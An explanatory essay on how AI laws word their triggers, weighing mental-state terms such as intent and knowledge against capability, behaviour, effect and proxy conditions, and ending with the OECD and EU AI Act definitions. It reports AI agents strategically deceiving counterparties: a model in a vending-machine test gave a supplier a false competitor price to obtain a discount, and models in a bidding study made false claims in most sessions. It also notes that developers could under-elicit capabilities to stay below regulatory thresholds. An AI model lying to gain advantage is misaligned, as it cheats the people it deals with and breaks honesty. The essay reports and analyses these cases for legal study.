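# Mental-State Terms and Capability Triggers in AI Law

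## Two ways to write a rule about AI

Laws about artificial intelligence (AI) must state when a duty begins. Some use words that normally describe minds: a system is "autonomous", it "understands" or "decides", or a developer "intended" some result. Others refer to what a system can do, what it did, what harm followed, or a measurable stand-in such as the amount of computing used to train it. The choice affects which companies a law reaches and whether anyone can enforce it.

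A trigger is the condition in a law that makes a duty, ban or liability apply. The trigger for a speeding fine is a number on a radar gun. For murder, it includes a state of mind, which a prosecutor has to infer from the weapon, earlier messages and what the accused did afterwards. The wording of a trigger determines whom the rule binds and what each side has to prove. Anyone who wants to avoid the rule can also see from the wording which fact to change. In an Aspen Digital handbook of legal definitions of AI, Nicholas Garcia finds that drafters in many jurisdictions struggle to write a definition broad enough to be hard to evade but narrow enough to exclude ordinary software.

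### One false quote, five triggers

Suppose a company lets an AI agent do its purchasing. The agent gives a supplier a false figure for what a competing supplier charges and gets a discount.

A very similar case appears in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 a vending machine, $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it could. In one run, the model was buying sodas from its regular supplier at $1.35 each. Soon afterwards, it emailed a rival firm and gave the regular supplier's price as $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and the supplier had refused. The rival firm matched the $1.00 price. Nobody lost real money, but AI agents now compete to earn the most from real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, so the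 supplier in a similar case could soon be real.

A legislature that wanted to deal with the false quote could choose among five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What it turns on | A rule of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-state | What someone knew, intended or understood | No one may knowingly give a supplier a false price in order to gain by it |
| Capability | What a system is able to do, whether or not it has done it | Anyone who deploys an agent able to win discounts with invented quotes must log its negotiations |
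| Behaviour | What a system did, as seen from outside | No purchasing agent may send a supplier a false price |
| Effect | The harm or other result that followed | A buyer must compensate a supplier who loses money after a false quote |
| Proxy | Something easy to measure that stands in for something harder | Anyone whose agent places over 10,000 orders a year must hire an auditor |

The UK's *Fraud Act 2006* relies on mental states. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it "is, or might be, untrue or misleading" and intending to make a gain or cause a loss. A prosecutor could easily prove the falsehood, since the invoices show $1.35 and the email $1.00, but proving that a person knew of it would be harder. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the prosecutor needs a human who knew, or a company to which a court will ascribe someone's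 knowledge (lawyers call this attribution). A purchasing manager who typed "get the best price you can" and went home knew nothing about any quote. The words "or might be" broaden the offence slightly, because a manager who had read about agents inventing prices arguably knew that this one might do so.

The obvious way to escape such a rule is to avoid finding out. Criminal law partly addresses this through the doctrine of wilful blindness. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that people who avoid finding out because they suspect the truth are treated more harshly than people who had an innocent reason for not knowing. However, the prosecutor then has to prove that the person suspected the truth.

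A rule with a behaviour trigger doesn't require proof that anyone knew anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, applies a test of this sort. As the FTC (2016) restated it, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do. The FTC lists misleading price claims among its examples. To apply a similar test to the soda quote, a regulator would need the email, the invoice and an argument that a rival's price matters to a supplier. If the supplier matched the quote, that would largely show that it does. The FTC's test is about consumers, so this version would have to refer to suppliers instead. A buyer could still avoid the rule by making true statements that mislead in a way that is harder to establish ("we were hoping for something nearer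 $1.00").

Effect triggers put the initial burden of proof on the injured party. An English example is *Damages for misrepresentation*, section 2 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967. The supplier must show that it entered the contract after a misrepresentation by the buyer and lost money as a result. The buyer then owes damages as if it had committed fraud, unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it up to the time of the contract. That defence still includes a mental-state term, but the buyer now has to prove what it believed, which will be hard for a company with $1.35 on its invoices. The supplier also has to discover the lie, put a figure on the loss, and persuade a court to treat the agent's email as the buyer's statement.

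A capability trigger applies before any false quote exists, and the evidence for it comes from testing. Any system that writes fluent English can write a false price, so a usable rule needs a threshold, such as a success rate in staged negotiations. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of six models. In 50 scenarios, AI bidders with private profiles of their true costs and limits competed for a client's contract, and another model with access to the profiles counted their false claims. The bidders made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of single-round sessions when the instructions did not mention deception, and in 90 to 98% when the instructions allowed it.

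Models that lied often did not necessarily gain by it. None of the single-round bidders won more than 12% of contracts. The researchers then let the models reflect on a session and rewrite their own strategy once. With deception allowed, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 12% to 56%. A regulator who tested Qwen before that revision would have put it well below a capability threshold that it exceeded afterwards. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's best performance are called elicitation, and a company that wants to stay under a threshold has an incentive to put little effort into it.

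Rules based on capability and rules based on behaviour can also cover different systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned more than Opus 5.5 on the vending test, $15,515 against $9,235, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Astra can presumably compose a false price as well as any other model, so a duty on every agent able to produce false quotes would apply to it, although a ban on such quotes would not affect it.

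Proxy triggers are the easiest to prove. The regulator counts the orders in the company's books and doesn't need to examine what the agent wrote. Several US state laws use training compute as a proxy, defining "frontier models" as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of users, defining very large online platforms as those with at least 45 million a month. But a proxy is only loosely linked to the conduct that concerns regulators. An agent that lies in every email but places 9,000 orders a year falls outside the rule in the table, and a company with 15,000 orders can split them between two subsidiaries to avoid the rule.

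### Whose mind?

Mental-state terms in rules about AI can describe a person, as in "the developer intended", or a machine, as in "the system understands", and people often confuse the two uses. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* asks whether a court should examine a person's mental state or the model's when the person hands a controversial decision to an AI to avoid responsibility.

The law has long practice in judging people's mental states. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) sets out how the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy grades *mens rea*, the mental element that a crime requires. Some offences require knowledge. Others require only negligence, meaning that a reasonable person would have known. Strict liability offences require no mental element. Hallevy also draws on the old doctrine of the innocent agent, which holds people responsible for crimes they commit through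 a child or an animal. That doctrine would readily cover a manager who tells a software purchasing agent to invent quotes, and no court would have to decide whether the software understood the instruction.

The machine use has already caused trouble once, in English fraud law. Before 2006, several offences under the Theft Acts required deception, so a prosecutor had to prove that the falsehood had influenced the victim's mind, as well as proving the defendant's state of mind. One defence lawyer recalls in the article *The Fraud Act 2006* how they would cross-examine a merchant to show that the merchant had not considered whether the customer was entitled to use the card. The requirement was an even greater problem when the falsehood was given to a machine. Baroness Scotland (2004), then a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the existing offence did not cover someone who gave false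 details to get paid data from the internet, because "a machine has no mind and so cannot be 'deceived'".

Parliament solved this by requiring proof of the defendant's mental state but not the victim's. Under section 2(5) of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a false representation counts if someone submits it to any system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The explanatory notes give the example of typing a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. So if the supplier in the soda case had also handed its negotiations to an AI agent, the false quote would still be a representation, regardless of whether the selling agent "believed" it.

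### Why machine minds are contested

A rule could still say that no agent may *knowingly* mislead a supplier, where "knowingly" describes the agent. Whether an agent ever meets that condition depends on a dispute in the philosophy of mind that has gone on for more than seventy years.

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The game measures how often the interrogator gets it wrong. In legal terms, Turing replaced a mental-state trigger with a behaviour trigger. The standard objection is that a mind and an enormous table of ready-made answers could produce the same conversation.

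Functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and others developed in the 1960s, does consider internal states. It defines a mental state by its causal role. For example, the belief that a soda costs $1.35 is the state that results from paying $1.35 and, combined with a wish to save money, causes its owner to look for another supplier. Either neurons or silicon can play this role. A functionalist could therefore accept that the purchasing agent knew the true price, provided that one of its internal states played that role. Similarly, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports that Lagioia and Sartor hold that an AI built with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions can have sufficient mens rea for a crime. That design belongs to an older, symbolic style of AI, and today's language models have no component that an engineer could identify as their beliefs.

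Daniel Dennett set a less demanding standard for having beliefs. Taking what he called the intentional stance means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. For example, it is easier to predict a chess computer's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits. On Dennett's account, to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail. Some recent legal writing takes a similar approach. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses "want" of AI agents in what it calls "a purely behaviorist sense", and *Operational Agency* (2026) would use a system's goal-directedness as a substitute for mens rea.

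John Searle thought all of this missed the point. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers are fluent, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that its symbols have only derived meaning, as marks on paper do because people read them in a certain way. On this account, "my current supplier charges $1.00" means something to the supplier who reads it but nothing to the machine that produced it. The best-known reply is that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the person inside does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work without the room, and would still not understand Chinese.

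Showing that a machine has beliefs and goals does not settle whether it has conscious experience. Someone can believe that a machine has beliefs and goals, in Dennett's sense or the functionalist's, and still deny that it experiences anything. *How to Count AIs* separates the two questions and does not claim that an agent feels anything when someone thwarts its goals. The wording of the Fraud Act does not require feelings either.

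Andon Labs counts a model's false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in its context window (the text available to the model as it writes) or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This is a sensible working test, and a functionalist or a follower of Dennett might accept it as a test of knowledge. Searle could accept every line of the log and still deny that the machine knew anything. More logs would not settle the disagreement, because it is not about what the machine did. Researchers face the same gap between behaviour and mental state. Ying and colleagues define deception as behaviour that "intentionally misleads", but their auditing model counts false claims.

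A court could pick one philosophical view and apply it. It could also ask whether the conduct would be a legal wrong if a human had done it, an approach that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses alongside redefining intent for machines.

### Enforceable and durable

A trigger is enforceable if an outsider, such as a regulator, a court or a cheated supplier, can observe and prove that its condition is met, and if the people it binds cannot easily evade it. It is durable if it still covers the right systems when AI abilities or philosophical opinion change. A trigger can do well on one test and badly on the other.

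The Fraud Act 2006 provides decent evidence that, for crimes by people, a mental-state term can last for years and still be laborious to prove. The Ministry of Justice's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) records that practitioners said in 2012 that cases had become easier to build once they no longer had to show deception or an actual loss, and that a larger share of defendants were pleading guilty early. Ten years later, practitioners still thought the offences coped with new technology, and prosecutors had started proceedings for 12,459 offences under the Act in the year to September 2021. Intent remained the hard part to prove, which a City of London Police team attributed to fraudsters who build "a veneer of legitimate business activity". The contributors were police, prosecutors and government bodies, with no defence lawyers, and the cases they describe all involve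 a human fraudster.

A rule that uses a mental-state term can keep working even when the term's meaning changes. The explanatory notes to the Fraud Act 2006 define dishonesty by a 1982 case, *R v Ghosh*, whose test included whether defendants realised that reasonable people would consider their conduct dishonest. The UK Supreme Court rejected that part of the test in 2017, and the offence remained in force without amendment. The older deception offences did not last as well, for reasons that had little to do with philosophy: machines replaced ticket clerks, so a condition about the victim's mind no longer identified the right cases.

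Triggers without mental-state terms can become outdated just as easily. Garcia gives the example of early US telecommunications law, which was written with circuit-switched voice calls in mind, so data networks were hard to classify when they arrived. Garcia thinks the most durable rules often target the underlying harm rather than the technology. *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* proposes that legislators drop the term "AI" and name the sources of risk, including techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment. Of those two examples, the capability seems likely to last longer as a trigger, because engineers replace their techniques every few years, while a machine that can move a pallet will still count as physically interacting with its environment in 2050. A threshold of 10,000 orders a year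 would probably become outdated soonest, because it would single out large automated buyers today but cover every corner shop once corner shops use agents too.

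## Arguments for and against dropping mental-state terms

Legislators can drop mental terms such as "intelligent", "autonomous" or "able to understand" from the definitions of the systems a rule covers. They can also stop requiring proof of intent or knowledge before someone has to pay or go to prison. The arguments for changing the definitions are fairly strong. The arguments for removing the proof requirement are good when the aim is to compensate a victim, but much weaker when the aim is to punish.

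### Regulate driving, not robots

Casey and Lemley (2020) argue in *You Might Be a Robot* that nobody, experts included, has produced a decent definition of a robot or of AI. They add that technical change keeps blurring the line between people, robots and "dumb" machines, so even a careful definition will soon cover too much or too little. California's legislature, for example, defined a social media "bot" so broadly that owning a smartphone might make someone a bot. US vehicle safety standards are too narrow because they presume that only humans drive, and so could exclude automated systems that drive better than people.

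Casey and Lemley conclude that laws should, whenever possible, "regulate verbs, not nouns". A rule against unsafe driving applies to whatever is driving, so courts don't have to decide whether the car is a robot.

The GUARD Act of 2026 illustrates the problem with nouns. The bill would have US intelligence agencies assess whether certain humanoid and four-legged robots belong on a federal list of risky communications equipment. It defines them as robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs". The Foundation for American Innovation's *nobody knows what a robot is* points out that this leaves out six-legged robots. A manufacturer could therefore escape the definition by adding two legs to a four-legged robot. The worry is that someone could take data from the robot or control it remotely, which has nothing to do with how many legs it has.

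However, some verbs already imply a mental state. "Drive" and "transmit" describe outward events, but "deceive" normally means misleading someone on purpose. A ban on deceiving suppliers is worded as a rule about behaviour, but a court would still have to decide what the purchasing agent intended.

Replacing "deceive" with "send a false price" removes the mental state, but the new wording also covers harmless systems. It would apply to the false price in Andon Labs' simulated vending test and to a program that trains sales staff by quoting them false prices. The drafter would have to add a limit, such as "in a real purchase".

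Verbs also help little with duties that apply before anything has happened. A duty to test systems before sale must specify which systems it covers, and that requires a noun. Casey and Lemley accept that the law must sometimes distinguish robots from other things. For those situations they propose "Turing's Razor", a method of identifying robots case by case. They offer six functional criteria for these "I know it when I see it" judgements, and think courts are generally better placed than legislators to apply them. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and to keep it short-term.

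This works better for disputes about past events than for planning. A company that has to decide now whether to register its product can't wait for a judge to rule.

### What a definition has to achieve

Jonas Schuett's *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* raises a related objection to leaving the definition to judges. Any definition the courts developed would have to meet the same standards as a statutory one, so courts would face the same problem as legislators. Schuett attributes part of the disagreement to legal tradition, since lawyers from civil law countries tend to prefer definitions in statutes.

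Those standards are six requirements, which Schuett draws mostly from constitutional principles in the EU and the US. A definition must not cover cases that need no regulation, because EU measures have to be proportionate. It must also not miss cases that need regulation, or the law will be ineffective. It must be precise and understandable. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The last two requirements, practicability and flexibility, are a matter of good drafting. Officials should be able to apply the definition with little effort, and it should remain usable as technology advances.

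Schuett then assesses existing definitions of AI and three alternatives against the list. The alternatives define a system by how it is made (technical approach), what people use it for (application) or what it can do (capability).

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids covering too much | No | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids covering too little | No | No | No | No |
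| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Definitions of AI fail largely because they rely on a mental term. Many compare machines with human intelligence, but experts dispute what human intelligence is. Others replace "intelligence" with the ability to achieve goals. These definitions cover harmless game-playing programs but exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably identify pedestrians, because the car doesn't achieve its goal.

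The alternatives do better, but Schuett warns against relying on any one of them. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both physically manipulate their surroundings, so a rule based on that capability alone would also put duties on vending machine owners. Schuett therefore prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples).

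Combining elements adds conditions to the rule, which excludes some harmless systems but cannot bring in dangerous ones that were missing. According to the table, all three alternatives already cover too little. For example, a police force could avoid the facial recognition rule by buying a system trained in another way.

Some of the marks for capability also look too generous. Schuett counts capabilities as precise because a system often either has one or doesn't. That is true of moving a box but not of negotiating, as the Qwen model's improvement after a single revision showed. For very advanced AI, Schuett considers general intelligence too vague to define and suggests "recursive self-improvement" instead, defined as an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance. A spam filter that retrains itself every night arguably meets that definition. One of the sample capabilities,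 the ability "to make decisions by technological means without human involvement", also contains a mental-state term, "make decisions". The term causes little difficulty there because an inspector can check whether a human was involved.

### Agents without intentions

The discussion so far leaves open what a victim has to prove after something goes wrong. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) addresses that question.

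1. In many areas of law, including criminal law and parts of the law on free speech and copyright, liability depends on what the actor intended or knew.
2. Today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do.
3. So people could escape liability by giving a job to an AI agent instead of a human.
4. People should not owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with a machine.

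They conclude that the law should hold AI agents to objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone actually had in mind. In practice, the law would hold the people and companies behind the agents to those standards.

Lawyers already have two strategies for dealing with actors who have no mind or whose mind is hidden. One is to ascribe an intention to them. In US tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), a court treats people who know that their act is substantially certain to cause harm as if they had wanted the harm. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other strategy is to impose a standard of conduct. Careless drivers have to pay for the damage even if they meant well, because a reasonable person would have driven more carefully. Where a human would be liable only for acting with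 purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and deploy the AI. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, such as the very high standard of care that trustees owe, a company that uses AI for the work would have to meet the same standard.

In the soda case, a court that ascribed intent would note that a discount is a foreseeable result of a false low quote, presume that the agent intended to get one, and hold the buyer responsible as it would for an employee's lie. A court that applied a conduct standard would examine whether the buyer had tested the agent, told it not to invent prices, and occasionally read its emails.

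Ayres and Balkin give the example of a chatbot that answers a question about someone's criminal record with a list of invented crimes. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, since a language model doesn't research a story. The chatbot's designers would have to take reasonable care in choosing training data, add filters, test the model and warn users. A warning alone would not excuse bad design. Users who publish the results are human, so the ordinary rules would mostly apply to them. If someone writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, a court should treat that as actual malice, the mental state that US law requires in such cases.

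Philosophers would attack premise 2, that AI agents lack intentions, but the argument does not need it. If agents have intentions that nobody can prove, a company could still escape liability under a law that requires proof of intent. A duty of reasonable care on the company would still prevent this, because the duty does not depend on whether machines have minds.

Ayres and Balkin's explanation of why the law considers subjective mental states is less secure. They argue that it does so to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker understood the effect of the words, because a stricter rule would scare people away from lawful speech. A program can't be scared, so on their view the reason for a subjective standard doesn't apply to it.

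Fear of paying damages might still lead a company to make its chatbot refuse to discuss any politician's alleged crimes, including the real ones. Ayres and Balkin address listeners' interests by arguing that US courts generally apply the same standard whether they start from the speaker's rights or the listener's. That doesn't really resolve the worry about over-cautious companies. Their reasonable-care standard does more to resolve it, since a developer that had filtered and tested properly would not be liable, although nobody will know what counts as "properly" until courts have decided some cases.

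### What gets lost without intent

Two purchasing agents might each email a supplier that a rival charges $1.00 for a soda. One read the figure on an out-of-date web page. The other has an invoice for $1.35 but writes $1.00 to win a discount. The supplier receives the same email and loses the same amount in both cases.

If one AI agent sends a supplier a false email because it relied on an incorrect web page, and another sends the same email because lying helps it reach its goal, a supplier who only wants the money back doesn't need to know which agent sent it. A regulator does need to know, because the two agents will behave differently in the future. Correcting the web page fixes the first agent's error, while the second will presumably lie again whenever lying helps it reach its goal. Even people who think machines can't be blamed therefore have a reason to care about something like intent.

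Mental-state terms also affect penalties. In US copyright law, a "willful" infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin say that a language model can't infringe wilfully, and would look at how reasonably the humans acted. Under their proposal, an AI company could rely on the defence of fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps against copying, such as filtering the model's output. They cite a similar provision in a 2023 US Senate bill on AI in finance, which would drop the mental element for securities violations and impose strict liability unless the person took reasonable steps to prevent them. Such rules judge companies by their precautions, so they could treat two companies with the same poor precautions alike, even if one company's agent lies strategically and the other's misreads web pages.

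*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, argues that manufacturers of agents that cause harm intentionally should face a higher standard than those whose agents cause it by negligence or accident. It defines "intention" narrowly, as the state of the world that an agent plans towards, and measures it with an "intention quotient". The quotient shows where the agent's behaviour falls between the least and the most it could have done to bring about a result. Suppose a delivery robot could have made the chance of a collision as low as 10% or as high as 60%, and its choices made it 55%. The quotient is (55 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 0.9, which suggests that the robot was planning towards the collision.

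The calculation requires no theory of consciousness, but it does require a model of the environment good enough to give the three probabilities. Such a model is feasible for a robot on a mapped street and very hard to build for an agent that emails strangers. A high quotient alone is also not enough to distinguish an aim from a side effect. An agent that negotiates as hard as possible comes close to minimising the supplier's profit, whether or not it planned to.

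### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think the law can keep the word "intent" and apply it to what machines do. Their main premise is that courts use legal intent to decide which promises are binding, assign blame and identify conduct that deserves closer scrutiny, and that it has never described anyone's inner life. If so, a court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold the people behind the agent responsible, without forming an opinion about the agent's mind. Gervais and Nay accuse Ayres and Balkin of underestimating how far the law has already moved away from inner states.

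Contract law offers strong support for dropping mental-state terms. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm that the owner claimed to have signed away as a joke. The court based its decision on what the owner's words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. US statutes on electronic contracts go further and recognise contracts that software makes without human review. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent.

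Their premise is weaker in criminal law. They cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court required criminal intent for theft of government property but accepted that juries usually infer it from circumstances. Morissette had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range, apparently believing the government had abandoned them. A thief would have acted the same way, but the Court overturned the conviction because the jury had not been allowed to consider Morissette's belief. His conduct was therefore evidence of his state of mind, not a substitute for it.

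Gervais and Nay accept that crime is the hard case. They would not attribute guilty intent to an AI system, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. Instead they would ask whether whoever deployed the system was reckless, meaning that they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In Gervais and Nay's experiments, agents pursued goals stubbornly and bluffed in negotiations. The more such evidence accumulates, the harder it becomes for a company to claim that it was unaware of the risk. A company that refused to stress-test its agent might be wilfully blind. They also suggest offences of endangerment, which would punish creating an unjustifiable risk before anyone is hurt.

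This seems sensible, but recklessness is itself a mental state, so in criminal law Gervais and Nay's proposal keeps the mental-state term and applies it to a human.

### Companies as a precedent

Companies are the best evidence that courts can convict something that has no mind. In *New York Central* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates by treating the acts and intentions of the employees who arranged them as the company's. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and accepted that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it.

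*Operational Agency* bases its goal-directedness test for AI on this doctrine of collective knowledge because the doctrine lets courts find corporate intent in the combined conduct of employees when no employee is culpable alone.

The analogy is imperfect because some employee knew each piece of what the bank was held to know, and the court only added the pieces up. In the soda case, no human at the buyer knew about the false quote, so there may be nothing to add. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a less famous rule that fits better, from a 1952 New Jersey decision, under which a company has notice of whatever is in its own records. The buyer's records contain both the $1.35 invoice and the email with the $1.00 figure, so under that rule the buyer had notice of both figures even if nobody had read either document. This would help considerably to prove knowledge,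 but it would not prove that anyone meant to gain by the difference.

O'Keefe and colleagues also cite Erin Sheley's objection to corporate mens rea, that jurors' intuitions about which outward signs reveal which mental states are unreliable for nonhuman entities. This objection applies at least as strongly to language models, which write fluent first-person prose whatever is going on inside them. Defenders reply that society benefits from distinguishing blameworthy companies from blameless ones. Because this argument rests on usefulness, it would apply to AI only if the distinction changed what developers do.

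### Functional intent and its five factors

Gervais and Nay distinguish three layers in response to a possible objection that treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional effectively makes the agent a legal person. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns whom a court will treat as having performed an act or held an intention. Governance covers ways of managing risk and compensating victims, such as regulation and insurance.

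Defenders of mental-state terms argue that attributing a mental state to an AI agent doesn't make it a legal person. The attribution can apply in tort without applying in criminal law or contract, whereas a legal person is generally a person for all purposes. Responsibility stays with the human or company behind the agent, and the agent gains no right to own property or to sue. The law on animals is similar. The owner of a dog known to be dangerous is liable if it bites someone, and nobody attributes a guilty mind to the dog. This reply succeeds against the objection about personhood.

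It is less clear that they have escaped the argument about minds. Courts and regulators would decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional by weighing five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system chose its own means, without a human directing it at the time.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing the same objective.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its designers built it to win trust or emotional attachment.
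- **Opacity:** whether anyone, including the designers, can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- **Deployment context:** whether it operates in a high-risk field such as finance or healthcare, or among children and other vulnerable people.

Of the five factors (autonomy, persistence, opacity, context and reliance), only the first two are evidence of purpose. Opacity and context are reasons for holding somebody liable, but a system isn't more purposeful because nobody can explain it, and moving a chatbot from a bank to a school doesn't change its aim. Reliance is mostly evidence about the designers. When a court adds all five together and calls the result intent, it is using the word for a conclusion it reached largely on other grounds.

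Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the factors "do not establish intent metaphysically", and they consider it an advantage that a system might meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law. Companies may disagree, since they would struggle to predict the result, and Schuett's requirement of precision is meant to prevent that uncertainty. The dispute over intent could also return in court, with one side's expert testifying that the purchasing agent persistently pursued a discount and the other side's that it only produced likely next words.

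A judge applying an existing statute can't delete "intent" from it, and may well need something like the five factors. A legislature writing a new rule can instead state the underlying reasons as separate rules. It could put the burden of proof on a company that can't produce its agent's logs, and impose a greater duty of care on a company that offers a chatbot to children. Gervais and Nay themselves recommend compulsory logs and would let courts draw adverse inferences from missing explanations, neither of which depends on calling anything intentional.

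### Duties on the agent itself

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on the AI agent. They call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning that it can act in the eyes of the law and owes duties, but need not have rights. The law already does the reverse with young children, who have many rights and few duties. Their argument assumes that capable agents can work out what the law requires and adjust their behaviour. If a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though we don't blame ordinary knives for stabbings.

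In practice, the requirement would fall on developers and users, who would have to ensure that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise government because officials often have immunity from lawsuits, so the threat of later liability does little to restrain them.

Most crimes require a mental state, and O'Keefe and colleagues list several ways to apply that requirement to AI agents. A court could adopt rules of thumb, such as that an agent "knows" any information someone entered into it during use. It could also examine the agent's instructions, its training and its written reasoning, though they warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Interpretability research, which tries to relate a model's internal calculations to concepts people understand, might one day show whether the model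 foresaw a result. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting judges and juries weigh all of this together, much as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes for companies.

The rule of thumb about knowledge is easy to enforce, because an investigator only has to check the text the agent received. It is also crude, because an agent, like a human, may receive hundreds of pages and not use the line that matters.

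O'Keefe and colleagues' most radical suggestion is to leave out the mental state. The Model Penal Code, a template for US state criminal laws, includes a minor offence of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. The offender must know that the statement is false or misleading, or be reckless about whether it is. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a version for AI agents called "deceptive business practice*". An agent would commit it by making such a statement if a reasonable person, given only the agent's information and its level of cognitive ability, would have foreseen the harm.

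This version handles the two soda agents surprisingly well. A reasonable person who had only the out-of-date web page would have believed the $1.00 figure, so the first agent did not commit the offence, but the second agent is liable because it had the $1.35 invoice. The starred offence therefore recovers much of what a purely behavioural rule loses, without anyone having to look inside the agent. However, it can't distinguish an agent that lied from one that had the invoice and overlooked it.

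The wording still has two problems. First, the original offence covers statements made "for the purpose of obtaining property", and purpose is also a mental state. A drafter could write "in the course of a purchase" instead. Second, to compare the agent with a person of the same cognitive capabilities, a court has to establish what the agent was capable of. The standard would rise automatically as agents improve, which makes it durable, but every trial could become an argument about test results.

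Someone also has to bear the penalty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which examines cases where AI agents direct crimes, finds a clear gap in responsibility. It suggests that the developer could be required to ensure that the agent follows the law, the deployer could be strictly liable if it doesn't, and the user could be forbidden to use illegal agents. Under that division, a supplier could recover damages from the deployer without showing that anyone at the company was careless.

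Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that holding humans liable will be enough. Agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, and a capable agent may cause harm in pursuit of its goal without telling anyone. They want courts to be able to sanction the agents directly, for the purely practical reason that an agent will avoid conduct that would deprive it of the means to reach its goals. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AI systems run, with its own assets and a digital certificate that must accompany everything it does. If such a company had bought the sodas, the supplier could sue it by pointing to the certificate on the order. The supplier could recover money only if the company had some, and a buyer that expected to be sued could make sure it had very little.

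## How laws define AI, and what reviews of the definitions found

Any rule that holds an AI agent or its owner to account must specify which programs count as AI. Many lawmakers use a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, first adopted in 2019 and has since revised. Under the current wording, an AI system is machine-based, has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD adds separately that systems vary in their autonomy.

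The EU's AI Act has almost the same wording but makes autonomy part of the definition, so a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". California's legislature used a close variant in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, the frontier-model law it passed in 2025.

"Autonomy", "objectives" and "infers" sound like descriptions of a mind. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are the most detailed official attempt to define them in terms an inspector can check. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to update them as new cases arise.

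### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The AI Act uses "autonomy" in a much weaker sense than the usual one of governing one's own life. Its preamble explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the European Commission takes this to exclude only systems that a person operates manually throughout. A program that turns typed-in data into an output counts as autonomous, as long as no human controlled or exactly specified that output.

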